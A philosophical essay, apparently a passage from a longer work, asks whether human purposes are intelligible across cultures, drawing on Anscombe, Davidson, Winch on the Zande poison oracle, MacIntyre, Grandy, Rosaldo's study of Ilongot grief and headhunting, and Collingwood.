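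In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls had defined a person's good by the plan of life it would be rational for that person to choose, and he accepted that this man's rational plan would centre on counting grass. Unlike Quinn's man, the grass counter enjoys what he does, but nobody else can see anything in it to enjoy.

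"I enjoy it" may be enough to make counting grass intelligible as a purpose. Lillehammer remarks that some intelligible tastes seem rationally arbitrary, such as preferring ice cream to pickled eels. Someone who hates eels can easily understand a person who loves them, because both know what it is to enjoy food. Similarly, plenty of people enjoy completing a list or writing down the numbers of trains, and the grass counter may be at the far end of the same range. It is harder to imagine that he enjoys nothing else. Rawls says that we would first try other explanations, for instance that the man has a neurotic dread of company and counts grass to avoid it. That would make his whole life easier to understand, but it would also change his purpose to getting away from people.

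### Must people see some good in what they want?

The thesis behind Anscombe's test goes back to medieval philosophers, who followed Aristotle in holding that people want whatever they want *sub specie boni*, under the guise of the good. The good may be trivial or illusory, but the person must see something in favour of the thing they want. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, held a similar view. As Lillehammer explains it, Davidson thought that people desire things because of features they perceive in them, and so one can express any desire as a judgement of value.

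The thesis matters for the comprehensibility claim because, if it is true, people always see something worth pursuing in their purposes, and an interpreter can look for it. If it is false, some people may pursue things they see no worth in, and no amount of information would help an interpreter find any such reason.

Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He pointed out that people who are exhausted, depressed or in despair can recognise that something is good and feel no desire for it. The thesis allows for this, because it says only that people must see some good in whatever they want. Stocker's examples of anger are a stronger objection. People who are furious or humiliated often want to hurt someone, and they want the harm itself. A defender can reply that revenge seems just to them, or at least satisfying, and often it does. But a man who smashes his own favourite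 cup in a rage need not see anything good in smashing it, and it seems forced to attribute such a thought to him merely because the theory requires one.

In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman argued that philosophers had drawn a false parallel between desire and belief. Since to believe something is to regard it as true, they supposed that to desire something is to regard it as good. Velleman replied that to desire something is only to regard it as something to be brought about, which a person can do without any opinion about its merits. He mocked Anscombe's Satan, who can want evil only after finding something good in it, as "a rather sappy Satan". A more convincing devil would be drawn to evil because it is bad. Someone in deep despair might similarly do something because it is worthless.

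Kieran Setiya raised a different objection in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). On his account, to act for a reason is to act with a belief about what explains the action, and a person can have that belief without thinking the reason is a good one. A man still scrolling through his phone at two in the morning might say that he wants to see what comes next, and add sincerely that there is nothing good about seeing it. He has told us his reason, and we don't have to assume that he secretly approves of it.

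Joseph Raz defended the thesis, most directly in *On the Guise of the Good* (2010). He argued that people who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons, and that a reason for an action is a fact that shows something good about doing it. He concluded that such people believe there is something good about what they do, even if they never put this into words. Raz distinguished desires from mere urges, which people may feel without seeing anything good in what they are driven to do. He also allowed for exceptions, such as actions that merely express a feeling.

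Setiya would reject the step from reasons to goodness. Raz is right that a good reason for doing something has to show something in its favour, but it does not follow that everyone who acts for a reason believes it is a good one. The man with the phone seems not to. Raz could say that the man is acting on an urge, but if he calls every such case an urge or an exception, his thesis loses much of its content. The thesis seems true of most of what people want, especially their large purposes. A person may smash a cup without seeing any good in it, but hardly anyone enters a cell for life, or trains for ten years as a surgeon, without being able to name something in its favour.

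Stocker's and Velleman's examples persuade readers because readers recognise the moods in them. Anyone who has been in a rage can imagine smashing the cup. This is a problem for a definition of understanding that requires us to see what the person finds worth pursuing, because the person may find nothing worth pursuing. It is less of a problem for Sartre, who wanted the interpreter to conceive the other person's purpose anew in himself. An interpreter can do that with a purpose that comes from despair by imagining the despair.

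### Getting to know the mud collector

Some philosophers think these examples are baffling because they are so short. According to the holist view, whether a want is intelligible depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. Davidson held this view of irrationality, and Lillehammer quotes him as saying that beliefs, intentions and other attitudes are "never irrational in themselves, but only as part of a larger pattern". Likewise, under Davidson's principle of charity, someone interpreting a stranger should look for a largely coherent person while allowing for some oddities. Lillehammer concludes that the mud collector is not obviously unintelligible, since Anscombe does not tell us about the rest of his attitudes or his surroundings.

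Suppose we learn that he grew up in a village that now lies at the bottom of a reservoir. In a dry summer the water sank, the old lane reappeared, and he would like a saucer of mud from it to keep on a shelf. Now his want makes sense. It would also make sense if the person who wanted the mud were a pregnant woman who craved the taste of earth, as some pregnant women do, although most people have never had such a craving.

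Anscombe could accept both stories, because each supplies a desirability characterisation: the mud is a memento in the first and tastes good in the second. The holist's view differs from hers only if it holds that a person's other attitudes can make a want intelligible without such a characterisation. Suppose the collector has a steady job, loves his children and talks sensibly about everything else, but wants a saucer of mud and, after years of friendship, still has nothing to say in its favour. Knowing him well gives us good grounds for thinking that he means what he says and really wants it, but it doesn't help us see anything desirable in the mud. The holist has shown that we can never prove a want unintelligible from a brief description, but not that a longer one would always make it intelligible.

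In Berlin's case, knowing more about the man with the pins might make his indifference to other people's skin harder to understand, for example if we learned that he was tender with his own children and winced when he cut himself.

### True by definition, or possibly false

A defender of the comprehensibility claim might dismiss these people as mad, as Berlin was inclined to do. In *Does Political Theory Still Exist?*, an essay from the early 1960s, he imagined someone who cannot see why it matters whether he kicks a pebble or kills his family, since either would relieve his boredom. Berlin said he would call such a person insane, meaning not fully human, rather than credit him with a different morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's account of pluralism makes a similar exception: people can understand one another's moral views unless they are so far from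 normal human sentiments that we would consider them deranged.

The exception may make the claim empty. If our only evidence that a man is deranged is that nobody can understand what he wants, then the claim means only that people can understand everyone except those they cannot understand. Anscombe's test creates the same problem. If it is nonsense to say that one wants mud and sees nothing good in it, then nobody really has such a want, so it cannot be a counterexample. In both cases the claim is true by definition and does not show how well human beings can understand one another. But if we do count these wants as human purposes, the claim may well be false, and a single real Radioman would refute it.

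We can decide whether someone has a purpose without asking whether we understand it. The ordinary evidence is that he takes steps towards something, tries another way when the first one fails, gives up other things for it and minds when he doesn't get it. A sneeze fails this test, however well we understand it. So, probably, does the behaviour that the French neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983, in which patients with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever objects someone puts in front of them. The sight of the object seems to trigger the action, without the patients pursuing anything. But if Quinn's man crossed a busy street to reach a silent radio and was upset to find the shop closed, he would have a purpose, even though it baffled us.

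Once purposes are identified in this way, the comprehensibility claim combines two assertions. The first, the old thesis of the guise of the good, is that people always find something worth pursuing in what they pursue. The examples of rage and despair give us reason to doubt it. The second is that anyone, given enough information, could come to see what another person finds worth pursuing. Radioman is not a counterexample to the second assertion, because he sees nothing in the radios that the rest of us are missing.

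On this reading, the claim covers only purposes in which the owner sees something, so it is a little narrower than Sartre's "every purpose". It is still not true by definition, because it asserts that others could come to see what the owner sees. Even if a man sees something in his purpose, which we can often find out by asking him, others might be unable to come to see it too. This part of the claim is also the one that matters to a historian reading about anchoresses, who has no doubt that they found something worth pursuing in the cell and wants to know whether a modern reader can see what it was.

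On this reading, we also have to investigate real cases that are easy to dismiss as madness. Some people want a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg. The psychiatrist Michael First interviewed 52 people with a desire of this kind for a 2005 study. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted their bodies to match what they felt to be their true selves. This doesn't settle whether a surgeon should operate, and many readers will still find the wish very hard to imagine having. But the wish has a desirability characterisation, and someone who has never felt that way about a leg may know the feeling that something about their body is not really theirs.

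A critic would need, to refute the claim on this reading, a purpose whose owner sees something in it that some other person could never come to see, however much that person learned. Such a purpose is hard to invent. Readers who can follow the critic's description of what the owner sees in it have begun to understand it, but without that description they cannot tell whether the owner sees anything in it.

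## Must people share beliefs and values before they can understand each other?

It is hard to see how outsiders could discover a purpose that they could never understand. Similarly, Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot identify a stranger's beliefs or wants unless we take him to be right about most things, so we could never be in a position to judge that his thinking was radically different from ours. If he is right, nobody could find what Sartre's critics are looking for. But his argument also means that people who understand each other must already agree about a great deal, which seems to leave little room for understanding anyone very different.

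### Starting from nothing

The argument rests on an imagined task, which Davidson called radical interpretation, of working out a stranger's language, beliefs and desires from behaviour and circumstances alone. The interpreter has no dictionary or bilingual guide, but she can see what people do and hear what they say in each situation. Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson also assumes she can tell when a speaker holds a sentence to be true before she knows what it means.

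The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the standard example, which comes from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai!" The interpreter notes that he holds this sentence true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit. After many such occasions she infers that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She takes this as evidence that "Gavagai!" is true, when someone says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit at the time. If she had a theory that gave a condition like this for every sentence of the language, she would know what its speakers mean.

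An interpreter has to assume something about people's beliefs to get from what they hold true to what is true. When a man sees a rabbit and says "Gavagai!", he says it partly because of what the word means and partly because of what he believes. If he believes that his dead uncle goes about as a rabbit, the word might mean "There goes my uncle". The interpreter can't work out either his meaning or his beliefs without knowing the other.

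According to Ellis, Davidson took his solution from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had dealt with a similar problem about choices. What people choose depends both on how much they want each outcome and on how likely they think it is. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee. Someone offers her tea if a coin lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, or else the reverse, and she does not mind which. Let *b* be her confidence in heads, and let *T* and *C* be the values she puts on tea and coffee. Her indifference means that

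*bT* + (1 − *b*)*C* = *bC* + (1 − *b*)*T*,

which simplifies to (2*b* − 1)(*T* − *C*) = 0. Since she prefers tea, *T* − *C* is not zero, so *b* must be one half. Her choices have revealed a belief, although we still do not know how strongly she prefers tea. We can now use the coin to measure her wants. If she would just as soon have water for certain as take the gamble, she values water exactly halfway between coffee and tea. All this assumes that her choices are consistent.

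Davidson makes the corresponding assumption about speakers. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter must assume that a stranger is largely coherent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. The coherence part lets her assume that he reasons logically, which helps her find his words for "not", "and" and "if". For example, a sound that turns sentences he accepts into sentences he rejects is probably a negation. The correspondence part lets her assume that, about things in plain view, he believes what she would believe in his position. If she would see a rabbit from where he stands, she assumes he believes there is a rabbit. Holding that belief fixed, she can work out what his words mean. She can then use the words she has learned from sentences about rabbits to interpret sentences about things that nobody can see.

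An interpreter can be charitable and still think that a speaker is sometimes wrong. Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place on each.) The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than we do, so we reinterpret the word rather than attribute a silly mistake to him. We can ask which explanation is right only because we already agree with him about the sea, the boat and the masts.

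Davidson adds that a fuller theory would also consider attitudes such as wishing a sentence true or intending to make it true, which would bring in purposes. Suppose a man leaves a bowl of milk at the edge of a wood every evening. He may believe that a spirit drinks it and want the spirit's favour, or he may believe that hedgehogs drink it and want fewer slugs in his garden. His behaviour fits both explanations, and the same ambiguity makes it hard to build a machine that infers people's goals from what they do. Talking to him would usually show which explanation was right, once we had worked out what his words meant.

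Davidson accepted that more than one theory might fit everything a person says and does. He compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers describe the same temperature. He also gave up an early claim that all understanding of speech involves radical interpretation. Ellis quotes a later remark by Davidson that his approach was not meant to explain directly how people come to understand each other in real life. The rabbit story is supposed to show what an interpreter could know and what she would have to assume, not how children or travellers learn a language.

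### Could a way of thinking be wholly untranslatable?

Davidson uses this account to argue against the idea of conceptual schemes, systems of categories through which different cultures or periods are supposed to organise their experience. On the strong version of the idea, a person with one scheme may have beliefs and hopes that correspond to nothing in another. He holds that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so a really different scheme would require a language we could not translate.

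Davidson observes that people who claim that others think in ways too different to translate usually go on to describe those ways of thinking. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wanted to show that Hopi contains a metaphysics too alien to be matched with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds, yet Davidson calls him "brilliant" at describing the world before a scientific revolution in the language that came after it.

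That shows only that these particular differences are smaller than they sound. One might try to rule out a complete failure of translation by arguing that any evidence that we could not interpret some people's noises would be equally good evidence that the noises were not speech. Davidson thinks this is true, but he doesn't want to make it true by definition. So he asks what, other than our being able to translate it, could make something a language.

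One suggestion is that a language organises reality or experience. Davidson replies that we can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. If a language organises rabbits, mountains and stubbed toes, it picks out the same things as ours, so we can start translating.

Another suggestion is that a language or theory *fits* experience. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is simply being true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he thinks our understanding of truth doesn't let us make sense of this. He relies on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. An acceptable theory of truth for German must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence. If we explain truth in a language by translating it, we cannot call its sentences true and also say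 that they cannot be translated.

Davidson relies on charity to explain partial failures of translation, which are more common. We can identify a local failure only because we have translated most of what surrounds it. We can then say either that the others have a different concept or that they share our concept and believe something different about it, and no evidence forces us to choose. Davidson does not conclude that all human beings share one scheme, because he thinks that claim makes no sense if it makes no sense to say that there are several.

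Davidson's argument is ingenious, but it moves rather quickly from what we could recognise to what could exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them could reason as Davidson does and conclude that no thought lies beyond their concepts, but would be wrong, because other people understand the theory of relativity and they never will. Their case also poses a problem for the comprehensibility claim, which covers every human being. A person with a severe intellectual disability may never see what a number theorist finds worth pursuing. Perhaps such a person could see the pleasure of solving a puzzle, but the claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to people with ordinary adult capacities.

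Ellis finds a similar gap at the start of Davidson's reasoning. Davidson assumes that an interpreter could discover beliefs and desires from the outside, and then draws conclusions about them from how an interpreter would proceed. Ellis argues that nothing Davidson says about interpretation supports this assumption, though Ellis doesn't claim it is false. If someone already suspects that other minds may contain purposes outsiders can't discover, Davidson has given them no reason to stop.

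### The poison oracle

The case that philosophers have argued about most comes from the Azande, who live around the borders of South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the late 1920s, reported in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) that they blamed most misfortunes on witchcraft, a power to harm that certain people inherit. The Azande knew that termites eat through the supports of a granary until it falls. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell just when certain people were sitting underneath.

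A Zande man could consult the poison oracle to find out who was bewitching him or whether a plan was safe. An operator who had observed the necessary taboos gave a chicken a substance called *benge* while someone asked a yes-or-no question. The questioner had decided beforehand which answer the chicken's death would mean. The British philosopher Peter Winch repeats one of Evans-Pritchard's examples in *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva* (the Spanish translation of his 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society*). The questioner first asks, did Prince Ndoruma put bad medicines in the roof of my hut? The chicken dies, which means yes. The questioner then has *benge* given to another chicken and asks whether the oracle spoke the truth. The second chicken survives, which this time means yes.

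When the answers contradicted each other or turned out to be wrong, the Azande said that someone had used the wrong *benge*, that the operator had broken a taboo, that witchcraft had interfered, or that the question had no plain answer. Evans-Pritchard saw that these explanations protected the whole system. In a passage quoted in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), he wrote that seeing an error in one mystical notion "merely proves the correctness of another and equally mystical notion".

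Evans-Pritchard did not think any of this showed a lack of intelligence. He remarked that he knew little about meteorology and attributed rain to natural causes only because everyone around him did. A Zande who believed that magic could bring rain had acquired the belief in the same way. Evans-Pritchard distinguished logical thought, in which conclusions follow from premises, from scientific thought, in which the premises are also true. By this standard, it is logical but unscientific to reason that because witchcraft causes illness and a man is ill, the oracle should reveal the witch. He concluded that Zande beliefs were coherent but mistaken. Yet while he lived there he kept a supply of *benge* and ran his household by the oracle's decisions, and he found this as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew.

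Winch accepted nearly all of this except the word "mistaken". He rewrote one of Evans-Pritchard's paragraphs to describe Europeans, whose scientific notions form a coherent web and who turn every argument for the oracle into a confirmation of what they already believe. Winch thought Evans-Pritchard might have agreed with the parody but would have wanted to add that the European is right and the Zande wrong, which Winch considered illegitimate. He argued that we test a hypothesis against reality by experiment, but what counts as a result depends on the methods and concepts of the science. Anyone who says that only scientific ideas agree with reality is therefore judging other practices by the standards of science, though those practices have their own.

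Winch also denied that he was a relativist. He thought that beliefs must be open to correction by something independent of the people who hold them, or else anything anyone said would be true. But science is not the only practice with such a check. God rebukes Job for having lost sight of who made the world, an error that no experiment could have corrected.

Evans-Pritchard found an apparent contradiction in Zande ideas about inheritance. Relatives who wanted to clear their family's name could have a dead man's intestines examined for witchcraft substance. Since members of a clan share their descent through men, one positive result should make the whole clan witches, and one negative result should clear them all. The Azande saw the point of the argument but did not accept its conclusion, because they had no theoretical interest in the matter. Winch took their indifference as evidence that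 witchcraft was not a theory. He said that a European who presses the argument has misunderstood what Zande ideas are for. According to Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch suggested that magical rites may "express an attitude to contingencies", a recognition that a person's life depends on things nobody controls. Winch also saw in witchcraft and its remedies a drama of resentment, revenge and expiation that lets people go on living together after a misfortune. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) points out that dealing with misfortune is fundamental to his reading.

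In the same essay, Winch argued against the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre had argued that we cannot explain why people follow certain rules without asking whether the rules are rational, and that we can judge this only by our own standards. His example was a Zande rite to protect the community's welfare. If disaster follows the rite, people say that someone present had evil thoughts. A disaster after a proper rite with no evil thoughts would refute their belief, but they can never be sure that they have seen one. MacIntyre thought the belief could count as rational only among people without science, and that we can recognise this only because we have science ourselves.

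Winch replied that MacIntyre never said whose rationality he meant, and that speakers of any language with a similar concept could use the same argument to treat their own standards as central. He added that the Azande distinguish technical measures from magical ones and use both on their crops. Their idea of magical influence is probably different from an engineer's idea of a cause. Even English speakers mean different kinds of thing when they ask what made John get married and what made the plane crash.

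Winch is persuasive about the crop rites but less so about the oracle. The man who asks about Ndoruma wants to know whether Ndoruma did it, and he uses a second chicken to check. The excuses for failed answers would have no point if nobody cared whether the answers were true. Winch himself says the oracle was the main way Azande decided what to do, and a man who gives up a plan because the oracle warns against it is trying to avoid harm, whatever else he may be expressing. H. O. Mounce, in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, which borrows Winch's title, voices the wider suspicion that followers of Wittgenstein have made too much of the idea that religion and similar practices have their own standards and are safe from outside criticism.

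This disagreement, however, matters little to the comprehensibility claim. On Evans-Pritchard's account, the man at the oracle wants to find out who is harming him and how to stay safe, while Winch's account adds that he is trying to come to terms with bad luck and with his neighbours. People who have never believed in witches can understand both purposes. Evans-Pritchard could see what the Azande hoped to get from the oracle without believing in witches, but he did have to share their beliefs about chickens, huts, illness and the malice of neighbours.

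### Birth, death and sexual relations

Winch had rejected science as the common measure, so he needed another way to understand an unfamiliar society. At the end of the essay he proposed "limiting notions", chiefly birth, death and sexual relations. Lukes finds these remarks "rather dark", but the main idea is fairly clear. To see the point of a society's rules, we have to see how they help people make sense of human life, and no conception of human life can leave out these three things. The customs surrounding them vary enormously, but every society has to give them a central place. Winch cited Vico, who observed that all the nations he knew of held solemn marriages and buried their dead, and T. S. Eliot, one of whose characters reduces life to birth, copulation and death.

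Of these three, only death is also among Sartre's limits. Winch uses his notions to suggest where an interpreter should look, without claiming, as Sartre did of his limits, that every purpose responds to one of them. Someone who asks how death enters into Zande life learns that the Azande blamed witchcraft for nearly every death, that relatives sought vengeance by magic, and that they asked the oracle whether the vengeance had succeeded. The same approach works well for an anchoress, who gave up marriage and began her enclosure by climbing into a grave.

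I think Winch can consistently tell Evans-Pritchard to judge the Azande by no outside standard and still bring in three notions that apply to everybody. He objected to using the standards of science to declare other practices mistaken, and one can hold that every society must find a meaning in death without holding that any of them has found the wrong one. But, as with Sartre's limits, an interpreter may know which of these notions a practice concerns and still fail to see the point of the practice.

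### A second first language

MacIntyre had once insisted that we must start from our own standards of rationality, but by the 1980s he had become one of the most effective critics of the idea that we can always translate other people's thoughts into our own terms. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that some people learn a second language as a child learns a first, by living among its speakers and taking part in what they do, without matching its sentences to sentences in the language they already have. He called this acquiring a second first language. A person with two first languages can tell what can be said in one but not the other.

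MacIntyre's best-known example is a place in the north of Ireland whose Irish name was *Doire Columcille*, the oak grove of the sixth-century saint Columba. English speakers came to call it Londonderry after settlers backed by London companies established themselves there in the seventeenth century. Both names refer to the same place, but for the communities that used them, each carried a history and a claim about who belonged there. MacIntyre argued that translating one name as the other loses what its speakers were saying. We can add an explanation in English, but the explanation doesn't do the same job as the name.

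This answers Davidson more directly than Whorf's or Kuhn's claims do. Davidson had said that any evidence that a language was untranslatable would also suggest that it was not a language. MacIntyre's bilingual speaker knows that both are languages because she speaks them, and she knows where translation fails because she has tried it. Davidson could reply that her examples are local, and that he never denied local failures. That is fair, since he was mainly arguing against the idea of a language that we could not translate at all. He could also say that the two communities differed in their beliefs about one place but not in their concepts. But that reply doesn't help the translator, who still has no English name that an Irish speaker of 1620 could have used in good faith.

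MacIntyre has refuted the view that understanding people means translating what they say into one's own language. But his main example is an outsider who learned a second language thoroughly enough to see what its speakers meant and cared about, so he has not refuted the claim that every human purpose can be understood across cultures and epochs.

It is still unclear whether people at home who speak only one language can understand the Azande. Evans-Pritchard had to write about them in English, where even the phrase "poison oracle" is misleading, since by his own account they did not think of *benge* as we think of a poison. He explained this, and a reader who follows the explanation knows what the questioner is trying to find out, but may not easily imagine asking a chicken about a prince. So MacIntyre's argument weakens the claim that books can make every purpose intelligible more than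 the claim that people can.

### What we would think in their place

Charity has long been suspected of making strangers look like ourselves, because an interpreter who assumes that others are right by her own standards may mistranslate them and miss where they disagree with her. Suppose a Zande man says that *mangu*, which Evans-Pritchard translated as "witchcraft", has made his son ill. An interpreter who doesn't believe in witches but wants the man to be right could decide that *mangu* means infection or bad luck. That would make his statement true, but she would have misunderstood him. Winch's reading of the oracle carries a milder form of the same risk, because it takes the Azande to be claiming less about the world and so leaves a modern European less to disagree with.

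The American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under this rule, we interpret people so that their beliefs, their desires and the world are connected in much the way ours are. Their beliefs may be quite different from ours, provided we would probably have held them too in their position.

His example is a man called Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person who really has a martini is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. If we wanted to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible, we would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul has no way of knowing about that man. Anyone in Paul's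 place would have mistaken the water for a martini, so we understand him better by taking him to be wrong.

The rule gives a sensible result for the Azande. Someone who had grown up hearing every serious illness discussed as witchcraft, and had heard each failure of the oracle explained, would very likely believe in witches. We can therefore take *mangu* to mean something we think does not exist. Evans-Pritchard was already reasoning this way when he compared the Zande's belief about rain with his own. Davidson's view was similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misleading to say, as Davidson sometimes did, that an interpreter should maximise agreement, because in practice she attributes false beliefs to a speaker whenever his history makes them more reasonable.

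Grandy's rule is harder to apply when the interpreter has to consider another person's wants. If she imagines having a Zande man's beliefs but keeps her own wants, she may conclude that after his son's death he would consult the oracle to protect his other children. To imagine having his wants too, she has to find out what they are by watching what he does and listening to what he says, because imagining herself in his position won't tell her. When she learns that he has spent months on magic to kill whoever killed the boy, she can draw on her own knowledge of grief and anger to see what he wants from it. Davidson later argued that interpreters must share values as well as beliefs with the people they interpret, but to understand this man she needs only to know what it is to want someone to answer for a death. She can know that while believing that revenge is wrong and that nobody bewitched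 his son.

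## What information is enough?

To understand a Zande father's vengeance, an interpreter needed to know what it is to want someone to answer for a death. In the late 1960s the American anthropologist Renato Rosaldo met men who told him plainly why grief made them kill, but for about fourteen years he barely understood their explanation. His case is an unusually well-documented test of Sartre's condition that the interpreter must have "sufficient information". Sartre might have meant information about a person's circumstances, beliefs, or the practices that give an act its meaning. Rosaldo had a great deal of all three, but he came to think that he had lacked an experience of his own.

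### A place to carry his anger

The Ilongot, about 3,500 people, lived by hunting and gardening in hills some ninety miles north-east of Manila. Rosaldo and his wife Michelle, also an anthropologist, spent thirty months with them between 1967 and 1974. Ilongot raiders would lie in ambush, kill the first person who came along, cut off the head and throw it away. Rosaldo (1989) reports in *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage* that an older man, if asked why, would say that grief filled him with rage and he needed a place to carry his anger. He hoped to throw away the anger with the head. He offered no further explanation when questioned.

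Rosaldo thought this answer too simple and looked for a deeper one. Anthropologists had explained many customs as forms of exchange, so in 1974 he suggested to an older man called Insan that the victim's death cancelled the death of the killer's relative. Insan replied that somebody could perhaps think such a thing, but that Ilongots did not. Rosaldo found nothing in their rituals, boasts or songs to support the idea either.

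While the Rosaldos were there that year, a man lost a six-month-old baby, the seventh of his children to die, and soon afterwards converted to evangelical Christianity. Rosaldo supposed that the man expected the new religion to protect his family from more deaths. An Ilongot friend snapped that Rosaldo had missed the point. President Marcos had declared martial law in 1972, and the men had stopped raiding after they heard rumours that firing squads now executed headhunters. The father could no longer vent his rage by headhunting, so he wanted another way to bear his grief. Rosaldo published this explanation in 1980. He later found his description so apt that he wondered how he had written it without feeling its force.

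Rosaldo had also seen the rage for himself. Michigan Public (2017) describes how Ilongot men reacted to a recording of a man they had loved, who had recently died. Their lips curled, and they told Rosaldo that the tape made their hearts feel *liget* and made them want to take a head. For him, defining the word was like trying to describe blue without having seen it, though he knew how people used it. *Liget* is a kind of anger that the Ilongot consider dangerous in excess but also value because it gives them energy for work.

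On 11 October 1981, on a trail in another part of northern Luzon, Michelle Rosaldo lost her footing and fell about 65 feet to her death. When her husband found her body, he was furious with her. How could she have been so stupid as to fall? He tried to cry, but rage blocked his tears, and over the following months it came back for hours or days at a time. He says he didn't grasp until then that the older men had meant exactly what they said.

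### What did Rosaldo lack?

The headhunters' purpose was intelligible by Anscombe's test from the first interview, because the men had said what was good about throwing away a head. But Rosaldo could not imagine a grief with so much anger in it, so he could not conceive the purpose anew in himself, as Sartre requires. If "information" means what one person can tell another, the fourteen years he took to understand show that a true statement, often repeated, may not be enough. If it also includes the interpreter's own bereavement, the case supports Sartre, since an outsider did eventually understand. But Sartre's claim is then harder to believe in general, because nobody can have all the experiences from which human purposes arise, and some people can never have certain ones, as men cannot experience childbirth.

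Rosaldo may not have needed to lose his wife to understand the men's rage. He admits that he had probably equated grief with sadness, and someone could have corrected that mistake by telling him more about grief. He notes that therapists routinely encourage bereaved people to talk about their anger, although the American middle class tends to ignore it. His training had also taught him to distrust one-line answers, so a colleague who took the men at their word might have understood more without any loss at all. Rosaldo himself seems to allow for this, since he says he tells his own story to make the rage more accessible to readers, many of whom have never lost a husband or wife.

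What the Ilongot had told him was useful even before he fully understood it. He says he recognised his rage at once, because of his brother's death in 1970 and what the Ilongot had taught him about anger. Their statements had prepared him to understand his own grief, which then helped him understand theirs.

The barrier was not mainly cultural, either. When his brother died, Rosaldo could not imagine the rage possible in his own parents' grief, though he was mourning the same man. Among the Ilongot, too, older and younger men raided for different reasons. The young men wanted the red hornbill earrings that only a man who had taken a head could wear, and they wept and raged because they did not have them. The Rosaldos sympathised with them readily because they had been young and unmarried themselves until recently. An American widower might have understood the older men sooner than a young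 Ilongot man could.

Even after 1981 Rosaldo did not claim to feel exactly what the headhunters felt. He compares their anger and his to two circles that partly overlap. He had vivid fantasies about a life insurance agent who refused to accept that Michelle's death was related to her work, but he did not cut off the man's head and celebrate. He learned about the rage through bereavement, but he had to rely on the Ilongot to explain why killing a stranger should relieve it. They said a man felt heavy and entangled before a raid, like a tree with vines clinging to it, and was light of step after a successful one.

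Rosaldo believed that nothing deeper explained why grief led to rage and rage to headhunting. Robarchek and Robarchek (2005), in *Waorani Grief and the Witch-Killer's Rage*, reject this, citing a similar pattern in Ecuador, where bereaved Waorani sometimes killed people they took for witches. They attribute the rage to how the Waorani define their experience, and to their worldview, values and ideas about the self. If the same is true of the Ilongot, Rosaldo was missing some information about their beliefs that he could have got by asking. His own essay gives this view some support, since he acknowledges in a note that the anger in grief varies between cultures and is absent in some.

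### Re-enacting a thought

R. G. Collingwood, the British philosopher and archaeologist, held that historians understand people in the past by re-enacting their thoughts. In *The Idea of History*, he gives the example of someone reading a Roman emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code. The reader may be able to translate every word and still not know why the emperor issued it. To find out, the reader must picture the situation as the emperor did, then see the possible responses and the reasons for choosing one over the others. In doing so, the reader repeats the emperor's reasoning.

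Collingwood meant "the same" literally. Suppose someone thinks for five seconds that two angles of a triangle are equal. That is one act of thought, which can't sensibly be divided into five or ten. If her attention wanders for three seconds and returns, she resumes the same act. Collingwood saw no reason why a longer gap or a change of thinker should matter. So a reader who follows Euclid's proof performs Euclid's own act of thought. Many philosophers would say that Euclid and the reader perform two acts with the same content, but on either view the reader has followed the reasoning for himself.

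Collingwood thought that feelings, unlike thoughts, cannot be re-enacted. "We cannot relive the triumph of Archimedes or the bitterness of Marius," he wrote, because a feeling passes and at most something like it can occur again. By this standard, Rosaldo already understood the bereaved father well in 1980, because he had worked out how grief, under martial law, could lead a man in that situation to the church. The rage Rosaldo felt a year later was his own and not part of historical knowledge.

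This division fits the emperor's case better than the headhunter's. A reader who knows what riots do can see why an emperor would want to prevent one, even without feeling the emperor's fear. But an older Ilongot man went on a raid to get rid of a feeling. A reader who has no idea how bad that feeling was cannot see why getting rid of it seemed worth weeks of hunger on the trail and the risk of death.

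Collingwood partly allowed for this. He said that to understand an author's thoughts, we must come to them "with an experience sufficiently like his own". A historian who writes about a way of thinking he cannot enter will only repeat names, dates and ready-made phrases. Collingwood called these "dry bones", which another historian may later bring to life. He also thought that a person might be unable to understand a subject at one age but able to at another. Rosaldo describes his own 1980 book in much the same way. But "sufficiently like" is as vague as Sartre's "sufficient information", and the difficulty is saying how alike the two experiences have to be.

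### Getting the joke

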